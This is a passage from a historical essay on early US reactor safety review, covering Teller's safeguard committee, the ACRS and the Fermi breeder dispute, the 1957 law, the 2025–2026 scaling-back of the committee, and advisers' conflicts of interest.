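| John Wheeler | Physics | Princeton | No |
| Joseph Kennedy | Chemistry | Department chairman, Washington University in St. Louis | No |
| Manson Benedict | Chemical engineering | Hydrocarbon Research, Incorporated | Yes |
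| Benjamin Holzman | Meteorology | Colonel in charge of the Air Force's geophysical sciences branch | No |
| Abel Wolman | Public health and sanitary engineering | Johns Hopkins University | Yes |

The AEC seems to have chosen the panel's members by considering how a reactor could hurt people. The panel's nuclear expertise came largely from people who had helped to build the bomb. Teller had studied the danger that uranium might accidentally start a chain reaction inside a wartime separation plant. Wheeler had published an important paper on fission with Niels Bohr in 1939 and then sat on the council that guided the engineering of the Hanford reactors. Kennedy had worked at Los Alamos. Holzman could predict where the wind would carry a radioactive cloud, and Wolman understood water supplies and had served on other safety committees.

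Mazuzan and Walker report that one engineer resigned after the first meeting because he thought safeguards should rest on experience, but they do not name him. He was not Benedict or Wolman, the two engineers in the table, since *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (McCullough, Mills and Teller, 1955) lists both as current members of the successor panel. The paper also lists former members who had served for long periods, but a man who attended one meeting would not be among them.

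### Trials on paper

Teller thought that reactor designers had to conduct their trials on paper because, unlike designers in other industries, they could not learn from real errors. A mistake in building a car might kill up to ten people, and one in an airplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

His "simple procedure" required the designers to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment that would make it impossible. The committee then looked for a plausible accident more serious than any the designers had discussed. If the members found one, they judged the analysis inadequate, and the designers could change the plan and try again. Otherwise, the committee could usually advise the AEC that the reactor would be safe enough.

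The engineer who resigned reasonably objected that nobody had operated these reactors, so nobody had data on how often a pump failed or a control rod stuck. But he concluded that the committee could not establish safeguards at all, which gave the AEC no way to decide about the first reactor of any new type. The procedure's real weakness was that Teller never defined "plausible" by setting a probability below which reviewers could ignore an accident, so two competent people could disagree about whether a plan had passed. The reliability of a favorable verdict also depended on how well the members could imagine possible accidents, which made the choice of members unusually important.

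### The high-flux reactor

In February 1948, the committee reviewed a "high-flux" reactor for testing materials, which scientists at Oak Ridge had designed to produce intense beams of neutrons at a power of 30,000 kilowatts. The AEC had just decided to build it at the Argonne laboratory's new site in DuPage County, near Chicago. Every committee member except Wheeler spent two days at Oak Ridge questioning the designers. Teller's signed report survives as an appendix to the *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee*, which a steering committee under the engineer Stuart McLain prepared in about 1950.

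The members first considered normal operation, including radioactive gas from the chimney, used fuel and liquid waste. They guessed that waste leaking into surface water might endanger cities 50 miles or more away. They then turned to accidents and quickly ruled out a violent nuclear explosion. The reactor needed water to slow its neutrons and keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction would stop without it. A runaway reaction would release less energy than a kilogram of TNT, too little to boil away the water.

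Losing the cooling water was much more dangerous. Stopping the chain reaction does not stop the heat, because the products of fission go on decaying. McCullough, Mills and Teller later gave a formula for a reactor that has run for a long time:

heat after shutdown = 0.07 × operating power × *t*^(−0.2)

Here *t* is the time since shutdown in seconds. A 30,000-kilowatt reactor would still produce about 2,100 kilowatts after one second and about 400 kilowatts after an hour. If a pipe broke below the core and the water drained out, the fuel would melt. The committee estimated that an hour after shutdown the fuel would still contain about 35 million curies of radioactivity, equivalent to about 35 tons of radium. About 9 million curies might be gaseous and could escape into the air.

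The members praised the design and accepted that careful work could make such an accident very unlikely. They still advised against the site because a release, "no matter how improbable", would be a very serious hazard to the whole Chicago area, and the prevailing winds made it worse. They gave much more weight to how bad an accident would be than to how likely it was.

The designers tried to change the committee's mind. John Huffman, an engineer on the project, calculated in June that still water in the tank would cool the fuel after shutdown without any pumps. Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, tested the idea with an electrically heated fuel element, and Teller watched one of the experiments. The results were good but answered only part of the objection, because they applied only if water still covered the fuel. Huffman admitted that a break below the core seemed to be the worst case, and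 for that he relied on reserve tanks and on the fire department arriving after 15 to 30 minutes. The committee had already decided that 30,000 kilowatts near Chicago was unsafe, and it did not act on his recommendations.

### How far away a reactor had to be

When the GAC discussed the Chicago decision in April 1948, Isidor Rabi complained that the safety arguments lacked precise data. He wanted a formula that used numbers for each aspect of safety. Wolman doubted this was possible with so many unknowns. Two months later, at Hanford, the Reactor Safeguard Committee tried to produce such a formula. Its members wanted the AEC to control the land immediately around each reactor, and they wanted the surrounding country to have fewer than 10,000 people and no installations vital to national defense.

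In September they divided the land around a reactor into two zones. The inner zone was a controlled area, where an accident could cause acute danger, and its radius depended on the reactor's power. The outer zone was a "hazard area", where people could live and work. Its size depended on the type of reactor and on local weather, water and earthquakes.

The best-known rule for the inner zone, usually dated to 1950, is

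*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

where *R* is the radius in miles and *P* is the reactor's power in kilowatts of heat. For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, the square root is 500 and the radius is 5 miles. The square root appears because the rule makes the area of the zone proportional to the power, so a reactor four times as powerful needs a circle twice as wide. A 1,000-kilowatt research reactor would need only about a third of a mile.

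A 5-mile radius encloses about 79 square miles, or 50,000 acres. McCullough, Mills and Teller estimated that a reactor of this size would contain as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium a day after shutdown, so there was reason for the precaution. But it would have been very expensive for an electricity company, which needed to build near its customers. The reviewers therefore also pressed for gas-tight buildings that could contain anything that escaped from a damaged reactor.

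The committee's concern extended well beyond the inner zone. In September 1948 its members told Zinn that they were uneasy about hazards within 12 miles of a 1,000-kilowatt reactor and feared danger within 24 miles of a 4,000-kilowatt one. These distances also grow with the square root of power, which would give about 66 miles at 30,000 kilowatts. Yet at the same meeting the members provisionally accepted a site about 20 miles north of Schenectady, New York, for a 30,000-kilowatt General Electric reactor, pending more work on the design. Schenectady, Albany and Troy lay at the outer edge of its hazard area. The decision was not strictly inconsistent, since the outer zone depended on the reactor and the place, but it suggests that the members relied more on judgment than on calculation.

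The committee would not recommend more than 1,000 kilowatts for Argonne. When Huffman asked what would persuade it to allow more, the members could suggest only that someone first demonstrate better automatic safety devices. He thought this amounted to building a 1,000-kilowatt reactor to prove that the devices were good enough for a 1,000-kilowatt reactor.

The members strongly favored Zinn's proposal for a large, remote testing ground. In February 1949 they formally accepted a site near Pocatello, Idaho, and the Commission approved it the next day. The AEC eventually sought 400,000 acres there and moved the high-flux reactor to the site. Teller's panel was one cause of the decision. Robert Bacher told his fellow commissioners that the panel's restrictions had made a proving ground imperative, though Zinn had already wanted one for months.

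### What reviewers paid and what they gained

Besides the "traffic cop" and "Brake Department" jokes, Teller recalled that friends eager for progress on reactors called his panel the "Committee for Reactor Prevention." The GAC's criticism in October 1948 is better evidence that the work annoyed people he knew. The GAC, which had recommended creating the panel, agreed that Teller's group had exaggerated the consequences of an accident and had perhaps held back reactor development without good reason. Two of the GAC's members, Enrico Fermi and Cyril Smith, worked at Teller's university.

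Some people whose plans suffered were more sympathetic. Zinn had lost the high-flux reactor and faced tight limits at his own laboratory, but he wrote in July 1948 that for a country with so much land and money, "a very conservative attitude on safety is not an unnecessary luxury." He had worked on reactor safety since 1942, and the panel probably took his view seriously.

The work took little time, as the panel met slightly more than three times a year on average, much less often than the GAC. The first year was busier, with members working at Schenectady, Argonne, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Washington between November 1947 and September 1948. They kept their regular jobs, and Teller spent much of this period promoting the hydrogen bomb. Scientists could therefore join the panel without giving up development work.

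The problem was also new. Mazuzan and Walker describe the panel's work as the first attempt in any major industry to foresee possible disasters and prevent them. No safety code existed yet, and a physicist like Teller surely found it more interesting to think of accidents that a reactor's designers had missed than to check compliance with a code. Although the members were part-time advisers, they could also see clear results from their advice, such as the move of a major reactor from Illinois to Idaho.

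No letters of acceptance show which of these attractions mattered most. The strongest evidence that the work was attractive is how long people stayed. Teller chaired the panel for its whole existence, and he, Benedict and Wolman were still reviewing reactors more than seven years after the Oak Ridge meeting. Only the engineer is known to have resigned early because of the nature of the work.

In 1955, McCullough, Mills and Teller explained their reasons for caution. They argued that people who worked at a reactor knowingly accepted its risks but its neighbors had no such choice, so protecting the neighbors was a moral obligation. They also feared that a catastrophe would delay the benefits of nuclear power, and they wrote that the reviewers were "exceedingly anxious" for rapid development. They were addressing an international conference on peaceful uses of the atom, where enthusiasm was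 expected, but Teller's career makes the statement easy to believe. He could see a safety review as a way to help reactor development rather than restrain it.

### Policy and the Industrial Committee

The commissioners chose to weigh hazards against the rest of the program themselves because, according to Mazuzan and Walker, they believed they could not delegate this authority and should not give undue weight to the panel's opinions.

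In practice, safety and policy were hard to separate. When the members visited Schenectady in November 1947, they feared that a distant site would leave General Electric merely operating its reactor instead of doing research with it. They were convinced this would be disastrous for American leadership in atomic energy, and they reluctantly concluded that a nearby site might be acceptable. By September 1948 they were more careful to leave policy to the Commission. They told Zinn that the only ground they could see for raising the power limit at Argonne was a Commission directive stating that the international situation required taking more risk.

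The AEC still needed advice on matters that fell between reactor physics and national policy. Mazuzan and Walker write that in the fall of 1950 it created a second panel, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, to balance the technical hazards against the "nontechnical aspects of reactor locations." McCullough and colleagues date the panel to 1949. It considered the sites of particular government reactors, taking into account population density, property values, groundwater and earthquakes.

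The AEC drew the Industrial Committee's members from industry as well as science. This widened the pool of possible recruits, since a person could judge a reactor's effect on property values without being able to design one. But the two panels' duties increasingly overlapped, and the AEC combined them in July 1953. In 1955 the merged panel included an employee of the Travelers insurance company, a Weather Bureau scientist and several people from chemical companies, some of whom presumably came from the Industrial Committee.

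### The hazards summary report

By 1951 the AEC had turned Teller's procedure into a standard document, the hazards summary report. Anyone planning a new or significantly modified reactor for the AEC had to submit one, usually before the AEC decided whether to build at a given site. If the AEC had to decide before the full report was ready, the designers could submit a preliminary version.

The report began by describing the reactor, its site and safety mechanisms, a detailed plan of operation, and arrangements for handling used fuel and waste. The designers then listed every hazardous feature they knew of, with the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their assessment of each. They had to explain how they had reduced the risks and estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release and how much damage it would do. They described where liquids would drain from the site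 after a major accident, what earthquakes of various strengths would do, and how the weather might expose people nearby. They also mapped the population and any vital industries, defense installations or public services within the possible range of an accident.

McLain's group organized its report on the high-flux reactor, by then renamed the Materials Testing Reactor, around an outline that the panel had issued in 1949. The group calculated that contaminated groundwater from the Idaho site would take about 140 years to reach the Snake River. It found only a few hundred people in the area of possible danger within 25 miles, few enough to evacuate temporarily. It also acknowledged that it needed more experiments on very fast changes in the chain reaction. The AEC had begun building the reactor in May 1950, before the group finished its report, so construction was already under way when the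 panel reviewed the safety features.

AEC staff read each report before sending it to the panel. If neither the report nor the staff's comments contained anything unusual, the members gave their opinion without meeting. For new types of reactor or major problems, they called in the staff and the contractor to answer questions. This let the part-time members concentrate on difficult cases, but it relied on the staff to recognize them.

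### The reactor at North Carolina State College

At first, the panel reviewed only reactors that the government would own. Then North Carolina State College proposed building a reactor on its busy campus, and the AEC was eager to help because it would be the first civilian reactor. The historian Thomas Wellock describes the review of this proposal in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part II*, the second half of his account of the project.

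The committee asked the college to write a hazards summary report covering dangers such as a runaway chain reaction or a large release of radioactive material after a fire, an earthquake or sabotage. The members also asked about leaks and accidental exposure during ordinary use, which mattered more than usual because students would be working nearby.

The college proposed a "water boiler", a small reactor with its uranium fuel dissolved in water. If the chain reaction speeds up, the solution heats and expands, which slows the reaction. Engineers call this effect a negative coefficient of reactivity. It works best when it acts quickly, and in a water boiler the fuel heats the surrounding water almost at once. McCullough and colleagues warned that in some reactors with solid fuel, heat might take up to a minute to reach the material that slows the neutrons, too late to stop a runaway reaction.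 People at the time believed the water boiler had a "student-proof" margin of safety. The college added interlocks, which block unsafe sequences of operation, and very dense concrete shielding to discourage sabotage.

The college also could not commit funds to such a long project without early approval, but it did not yet have a complete design for the committee to approve. The AEC therefore divided its decision in two. Once the college had dealt with the most important safety questions in the design, the AEC signed a contract to supply enriched uranium, and construction could begin. The AEC withheld the fuel until the college had answered every remaining question and passed a final inspection.

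The government owned all the enriched uranium, so the college could not have started the reactor without satisfying the AEC. The reactor began operating in September 1953.

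## The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the Fermi reactor dispute, 1953 to 1957

The reactor at North Carolina State College was small, and the college could satisfy its reviewers by answering their questions one at a time. In 1956 the merged panel, the ACRS, had to judge a much larger reactor of a less familiar kind, which the AEC's chairman was eager to see built near Detroit. The case tested whether eminent part-time advisers would withhold approval from a project the AEC wanted. It also started an argument over whether such people would keep serving if the public could read their advice.

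### More meetings for part-time members

The AEC chose the ACRS's members itself and seems to have relied on people it already knew. Teller, Benedict and Wolman stayed on from the first panel. C. Rogers McCullough, a Monsanto researcher trained in chemistry who had chaired the Industrial Committee, replaced Teller as chairman. By 1955 the members also included Harvey Brooks, a professor of engineering and applied physics at Harvard, and Donald Rogers of the Allied Chemical and Dye Corporation. Like the first panel's members, they kept their regular jobs.

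The work soon began to strain this arrangement. The committee held seven full meetings in the year or so to April 1955, about twice the first panel's pace, and Mazuzan and Walker report that subcommittees met before each one to study particular reactors. Kenneth Nichols, the general manager, responded by proposing the full-time hazards staff that Tammaro later headed. Tammaro hoped the committee could eventually confine itself to giving advice, but in the meantime its members still did much of the analysis themselves.

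### A breeder reactor on Lake Erie

Walker Cisler, president of the Detroit Edison Company, was an early enthusiast for nuclear power. He organized a group of 42 utilities, manufacturers and engineering interests to design a reactor, with the physicist Hans Bethe as a consultant. He also organized a second group, the Power Reactor Development Company, to build and own it. In August 1955 the AEC accepted a proposal for a plant that would produce 100 megawatts of electricity. The company's trustees named the plant after Enrico Fermi.

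The plant would use a fast breeder reactor. In most reactors, water or another material slows the neutrons that fission releases, from about 10,000 miles per second to about one. A fast reactor has no such material, so its neutrons are still moving at several thousand miles per second when they split other atoms. A breeder uses its spare neutrons to turn uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, which can. The Detroit design surrounded a core of enriched uranium with a blanket of uranium-238, and its designers expected the reactor to make at least as much fuel as it used.

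Liquid sodium would carry the heat away. Sodium transfers heat very well, and its high boiling point meant the designers did not need to keep it under high pressure. But it can burn or explode if it touches air or water, so they put a second loop of sodium between the radioactive sodium in the reactor and the water that would make steam for the turbine. They also enclosed the reactor in a gastight steel building.

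The company had chosen a 900-acre site at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about seven miles from Monroe and about thirty from both Detroit and Toledo. A plant of this size produces roughly 300,000 kilowatts of heat, and the first panel's formula would have required a controlled zone around it about 5.5 miles in radius, or some 60,000 acres. The company was relying on its steel building instead of distance.

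Brooks, Benedict and Rogers formed a subcommittee to study the project. After two meetings with the company in the spring of 1955, they tentatively accepted the site and did not insist on a prototype somewhere more remote, though they urged much more testing. The full committee was more doubtful when it met on June 30. Its members liked the site's weather, water and geology, but warned that the company's safety calculations had "not been established experimentally". They said they could not recommend operating the reactor so close to a populated area until experiments had confirmed the calculations.

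### The meltdown in Idaho

Much of what anyone knew about fast reactors came from the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, a small reactor that the Argonne laboratory ran at the AEC's Idaho site. Experiments there showed that under certain conditions the chain reaction sped up as the core grew hotter, unlike the reaction in North Carolina's water boiler, which slowed itself down as it heated. Argonne's scientists decided to investigate further, knowing that they might melt the fuel.

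On November 29, 1955, the scientists started the reactor at low power, then slowly raised the power while sharply reducing the flow of coolant. When it was time to shut the reactor down, the operator misunderstood the chief scientist's signal and lowered the control rods with a slow motor instead of a faster method. The chief scientist noticed and triggered the fast shutdown. It was over within two seconds, but part of the core had melted. The scientists later concluded that heat had bent the fuel rods, which made the chain reaction speed up.

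The company took these results into account and applied for a construction permit in January 1956. When the subcommittee met the company's representatives in Detroit on March 20, they worked through imagined accidents, much as Teller's panel had done. Wayne Jens, a physicist on the company's team, had calculated that if the sodium boiled away and the blanket squeezed the core, the energy released would equal five tons of TNT. He did not yet have figures for two other accidents. In one, a substance containing hydrogen got into the core. In the other, melted fuel collected at the bottom of the reactor and the rest of the core fell on top of it. The subcommittee members agreed that they could not make an informed judgment without further study.

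### The letter of June 1956

The full committee met in Chicago on June 3, and three days later McCullough reported its conclusions in a letter to Kenneth Fields, who had succeeded Nichols as general manager. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but they found "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that it could operate there without danger to the public. They doubted that enough evidence would exist by the time the company applied for an operating license unless the AEC expanded its own research on fast reactors, and they could not say whether even an expanded program would produce enough evidence in time.

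In the letter, the members asked the AEC to test a new core in the Idaho reactor, designed so that its rods could not bend. The company had to show that its reactor would slow itself down as it heated, strongly enough to prevent a meltdown. Someone also had to show that pieces of a melting core could not fall together, restart the chain reaction and burst the steel building. If nobody could show this, the members wanted the AEC to turn its next experimental breeder into a true prototype of the Detroit reactor. The AEC planned to start that breeder in 1959, and the company hoped to start the Detroit reactor in 1959 or 1960.

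The letter shocked the company's officials. It surprised the AEC even more, because it expressed serious doubts about the agency's own research program.

All the members had agreed to the letter, but it was a compromise. On June 21 Brooks told AEC staff that it reflected the views of a cautious majority, which included Benedict, and that he belonged to a more hopeful minority. The members differed over how likely the proposed experiments were to provide the assurance they wanted. Brooks put his own confidence at "about 95%" and that of some colleagues "as low as 50%." Mazuzan and Walker's account leaves some doubt about what these percentages measured. Since Brooks was one of the optimists, they were presumably levels of confidence that the experiments would succeed, not estimates of the chance of an accident.

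In two letters, Brooks wrote that some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. He did not know whether the AEC should grant a construction permit. He thought the committee had a duty to take the most conservative position on the danger to the public, while the Commission had to decide how much risk the project was worth. He thought the best argument for a prototype was that new technologies always produce surprises, often from "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that experiments on known problems would not reveal them. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal inside the finished reactor blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted.

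Brooks's division of duties probably made it easier for members to be cautious, because they did not have to weigh their doubts against the country's progress in nuclear power or the $8 million that Strauss said the company had already spent. But it also left the commissioners free to go ahead despite the warning.

### The permit

The AEC's staff agreed that nobody yet knew enough to operate the reactor safely, but they thought the problems could be solved in time. In July the company promised to do many of the experiments the committee had requested. On August 1 Harold Price, the lawyer who headed the AEC's licensing division, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and disagreed only about how likely the company was to solve them.

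Commissioner Thomas Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its views since June. McCullough said it had not, and Murray voted against the permit. Strauss, Libby and Harold Vance voted for it. Von Neumann was too ill to take much part in the Commission's work that year. Vance, who had come from the car industry, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a construction permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting might delay "a very important program." He insisted that the announcement describe the permit as conditional, because the company could not run the reactor until it had resolved the safety questions.

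The Commission had not exactly overruled its advisers, since their letter was mostly about operating the reactor. McCullough, who was about to take a full-time AEC post while remaining chairman, told the other members that he considered the outcome "temporarily a happy solution." This was generous, because the more the company spent on construction, the harder it would be for the AEC to refuse an operating license later. Still, the committee had done its job. Its members included chemical company employees and scientists who strongly favored nuclear power, and they unanimously declined to endorse a project that the AEC badly wanted.

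### Murray's disclosure and the quarrel with Congress

The committee's letter had become partly public a month before the vote. On June 28 Strauss told a House appropriations subcommittee that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Murray read the letter's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. He was asking for more research money, because the subcommittee had cut the AEC's request from $55 million to $15 million. He also took the news to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee. Anderson wrote in his memoirs that Murray expected the AEC to ignore the warning. Murray may also have gone to Anderson because he and Strauss often clashed.

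Anderson demanded a copy of the letter. The AEC sent one on July 13 with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee returned it the same day. Anderson then told the governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, what the letter contained. Williams asked the AEC for a copy, but it refused. After the AEC issued the permit on August 4, Anderson accused it of "star chamber" proceedings and promised an investigation. Three labor unions asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing, which began a long legal fight that the AEC eventually won. The AEC released the letter on October 9.

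The quarrel was about politics as well as safety. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build power reactors, while Strauss wanted private companies to do it, and 1956 was an election year. Anderson and Strauss also had a long-standing feud. But the dispute left Congress with the practical question of whether the AEC could withhold its safety advisers' reports.

### Whether publicity would drive members away

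The commissioners discussed this on October 17, when they considered a rule that would keep most internal documents out of the AEC's public files. Murray wanted to publish the committee's reports because he thought this would help the public trust the nuclear power program. Libby replied that it might become impossible to retain highly qualified members if "their individual positions would be made public." As a compromise, the two men agreed that the AEC would decide case by case whether to publish summaries that did not identify individual members.

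Price had raised a related worry with the Joint Committee's staff a few days earlier. He expected reports to become less candid if their authors knew outsiders would read them. Vance, however, came to favor giving Congress the reports. In November he told his colleagues that many Americans thought the AEC was needlessly secretive. He also believed the average person cared more about the advisory committee's opinion than about the scientific facts behind it.

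Libby's argument was a reason to withhold the minutes of Brooks's private meeting with AEC staff, but not the letter of June 6. The letter gave the committee's collective view, and Brooks revealed which members were cautious and which were hopeful only in the meeting. The AEC could have published the letter and kept the minutes confidential, which would have given Anderson most of what he wanted without exposing individual members.

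Strauss did not arrange to ask the members themselves until November 14, after Murray asked whether they objected. McCullough at first opposed giving the reports to the Joint Committee. He then telephoned the other members, who were scattered around the country. They agreed that the Joint Committee should have the reports it had requested, though a majority did not want this to become a regular practice.

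The members' answers are the best direct evidence on Libby's claim, although they concerned only a few reports and one congressional committee. The members clearly preferred privacy, but Mazuzan and Walker do not mention anyone threatening to resign, either during this poll or after Murray's disclosure. Strauss sent the reports to Anderson and insisted that this set no precedent.

### What the 1957 law required

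Anderson was not satisfied with an exception. In a study of AEC licensing completed in March 1957, the Joint Committee's staff suggested that Congress might give the ACRS a basis in law. Anderson introduced a bill the same month that provided for a fifteen-member committee, which would have to review every application for a power reactor or a large test reactor. Its reports would be public, and the AEC would have to hold a public hearing on each application.

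Fields still thought that published reports might be less candid. He also warned that the extra reviews would leave the members less time for other work, such as developing safety standards. The Commission nevertheless accepted the bill, because Anderson had attached it to one the AEC badly wanted. The Price-Anderson Act promised government money to cover damage from a reactor accident beyond what private insurers would pay. A General Electric executive had testified that without it his company would stop work on a power reactor near Chicago. President Eisenhower signed the combined law on September 2, 1957.

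The law still allowed the Commission to go ahead against the committee's recommendation, but the public would now know what the committee had said. Representative Chet Holifield of California had proposed forbidding the AEC from licensing any reactor on which the committee had reported unfavorably, which he said would "give the Reactor Committee some teeth." The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment.

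### Service after 1957

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards started issuing formal reports within about two months. One of the earliest, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), dealt with a proposed test reactor three miles south of Sandusky, Ohio. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the committee in 1975, lists 22 letter reports for 1958. They cover private power plants and the government's research reactors at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven.

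Two later committee letters show roughly how much time this work took. *Hallam Nuclear Power Facility (HNPF)* (1960) records the committee's twenty-third meeting, in January 1960. *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) records its forty-fourth, in October 1962, when it considered the Detroit company's application to run the finished Fermi reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat. The committee therefore met about eight times a year, more than twice as often as Teller's panel. The letters give dates for three meetings, each of which lasted three days. If this was typical, members spent about 24 days a year in full sessions, compared with 11 to 16 for the GAC. Subcommittee work took additional time.

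The committee could hardly have kept up this pace while losing qualified members, so Libby's fear probably did not come true on any large scale. However, the letters can't show who declined to join, whether new members were as able as the old ones, or whether Price was right that published reports would be less frank.

### The committee in 2025 and 2026

The ACRS still exists, and the president alone cannot abolish it because it is established by law. In Executive Order 14300, issued on May 23, 2025, the White House (2025) directed the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations." The committee's reviews of permits and licenses were to focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the order, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee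 had recently added members and expertise to review new reactor designs and would now have to lose members.

By 2026 the committee was already working within the narrower limits. The NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* lists its minimum duties as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards, though the Commission may give it others. In October it reported on four gas-cooled reactors that a company plans to build beside a chemical plant in Texas. It reviewed only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics" affecting their safety, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026).

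The NRC then moved to write these limits into its regulations. In the agency's November 12 announcement, published by Newsroom America as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most." The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also endorsed it.

Gayed (2026), who welcomes the change, describes the rule in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors. The committee would no longer automatically review license renewals, of which the NRC expects 85, and it would need the Commission's approval to start its own studies. The rule would also scale back the committee's three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research. The NRC estimates that dropping the renewal reviews would save 87.5 hours of review time and $23,000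 in travel per renewal.

Under the new rule, the committee would still review a reactor as unfamiliar as the Fermi plant. But in 1956 its members also criticized the AEC's research program, and the rule would give them fewer regular occasions for such criticism. The NRC published the rule on November 17, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 17. The rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant objections force the agency to withdraw it.

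## Advisers who also held Atomic Energy Commission contracts

The committee that questioned the Fermi reactor included employees of Monsanto and Allied Chemical, two companies that did business with the AEC. Such ties were common among the agency's advisers. Usually the adviser's employer, not the adviser, held the contract, but an adviser could still give an opinion on work that paid his own laboratory, university or company.

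### Why the conflicts were built in

Before 1954, a physicist could become an expert on reactors or bombs only by working in the government's program, usually for a contractor, so an American reactor expert with no tie to the AEC was very hard to find.

Other government agencies had a similar problem. *Preventing Conflicts of Interest on the Part of Advisors and Consultants*, a memorandum President Kennedy issued in February 1962, describes a scientist who works for a university, advises the government part-time and also consults for a private company. The government might be paying both the university and the company for work in the field on which it wanted the scientist's advice.

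The AEC's advisers had ties of very different strengths.

| Adviser | Panel | Employer | Employer's AEC business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Seaborg | GAC | University of California | Operated Los Alamos |
| Enrico Fermi and Cyril Smith | GAC | University of Chicago | Operated Argonne |
| Isidor Rabi | GAC | Columbia University | Helped sponsor Brookhaven |
| Hartley Rowe | GAC | United Fruit Company | None obvious |
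| Herbert Parker | 1947 board on safety and industrial health | General Electric | Operated Hanford |
| Edward Teller | Reactor Safeguard Committee | University of Chicago (in 1948) | Operated Argonne |
| C. Rogers McCullough | ACRS | Monsanto | Operated Mound Laboratory in Ohio, which made bomb parts |
| Donald Rogers | ACRS | Allied Chemical and Dye | Processed uranium for the AEC by the end of the 1950s |

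### What the law barred

Several criminal statutes restricted what federal employees could do for private parties. According to Kennedy's memorandum, these statutes also applied to part-time advisers, even unpaid ones, unless Congress had made an exception. The table uses the section numbers in force in the 1950s.

| Section | What it barred | Were AEC advisers exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| 281 | Taking private pay for services in a matter before a federal agency | Partly |
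| 283 | Helping someone press a claim against the government | Partly |
| 284 | Pressing claims connected with one's former duties, for two years after leaving | Partly |
| 434 | Acting for the government in business with a firm in whose profits one had an interest | No |
| 1914 | Taking outside pay in connection with one's government work | No |

The 1946 Act exempted members of the GAC and the AEC's other advisory boards from earlier versions of the first three rules, except where those rules banned a member from "receiving compensation in respect of any particular matter which directly involves the ..." A GAC member could therefore accept a fee for helping a company with a Navy contract, but not for helping it with an AEC contract. The 1954 Act repeated the exemption with the newer section numbers, and the 1957 law that gave the ACRS a statutory basis extended it to that committee.

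The exemption was narrower than it first appears, but the rules it left in place hardly restricted advice, even when it helped the adviser's employer. The law was much stricter about who paid the adviser. Section 434 covered people who transacted business for the government, which arguably did not include an adviser who told the Commission that a reactor was safe. It also applied only to people with an interest in a firm's profits, so it did not literally cover a professor at a nonprofit university.

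In March 1959 the Justice Department sent the AEC an opinion that made the advisers' position less comfortable. A CIA file note identifies it as a letter from Malcolm Wilkey, a Justice Department lawyer, to AEC chairman John McCone. Houston (1962), the CIA's general counsel, recalled in *Conflicts of Interest* that his agency had seen no problem with its own advisers in 1959 but later grew concerned because the ruling to the AEC was stricter. If government lawyers were unsure how the statutes applied, a chemist who attended a few meetings a year probably was too.

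Congress amended the exemption that September. *Public Law 86-300* (1959) limited the ban on pay in AEC matters to pay "from a source other than a nonprofit educational institution." A professor could now draw his university salary while he worked on an AEC matter for the university. The change did not help advisers from chemical companies. Its timing suggests that the opinion had worried the AEC's academic advisers, though Congress may have had other reasons.

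### Chicago scientists and the Argonne laboratory

The University of Chicago ran Argonne under contract, and its professors sat on both the General Advisory Committee (GAC) and the first safety panel. Argonne is therefore the best case for testing whether a university's contract influenced its employees' advice.

The Commission's decision to concentrate its reactor development at Argonne plainly benefited the university that employed Fermi and Smith. The GAC probably had some influence on the decision, but it is hard to find out what either man said about it. The GAC's advice on the AEC's arrangements with its contractors was the advice most likely to affect an employer's income. Its members wrote in 1952 that they typically discussed these arrangements informally and made no recorded recommendation.

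In October 1948 the GAC complained that Teller's panel was too cautious. The complaint also suited the University of Chicago, because the panel had restricted Argonne. But all the GAC's members wanted reactors to succeed, which explains the complaint at least as well as loyalty to an employer does. Rabi, who worked at Columbia, had already criticized the panel's arguments.

Teller's panel advised against building the high-flux reactor at Argonne, which his own university ran, but provisionally accepted a General Electric reactor of the same power north of Schenectady. He clearly did not protect Argonne, but the decisions do not prove that he was harder on it, because the sites were different.

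He had little money at stake, because his salary as a Chicago professor did not depend on the power of Argonne's reactors. He also lived in the city that an accident would have threatened. The stronger pressure on a scientist in his position probably came from colleagues whose projects he was delaying.

### A chemical company's employee on the Fermi review

Donald Rogers of Allied Chemical sat on the three-man subcommittee that first studied the Fermi reactor. His company had a less direct interest in the outcome than a university has in its own laboratory. A supplier to the nuclear industry might gain if the AEC approved reactors quickly, but a serious accident near Detroit could have ruined the industry.

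Little in Rogers's record suggests that he favored the industry. He tentatively accepted the site along with the rest of the subcommittee, and later joined the full committee's unanimous letter expressing doubt. Mazuzan and Walker do not report whether he belonged to the committee's cautious majority or its hopeful minority. The minority included Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor, so members from industry were not the only ones inclined to let the project go ahead.

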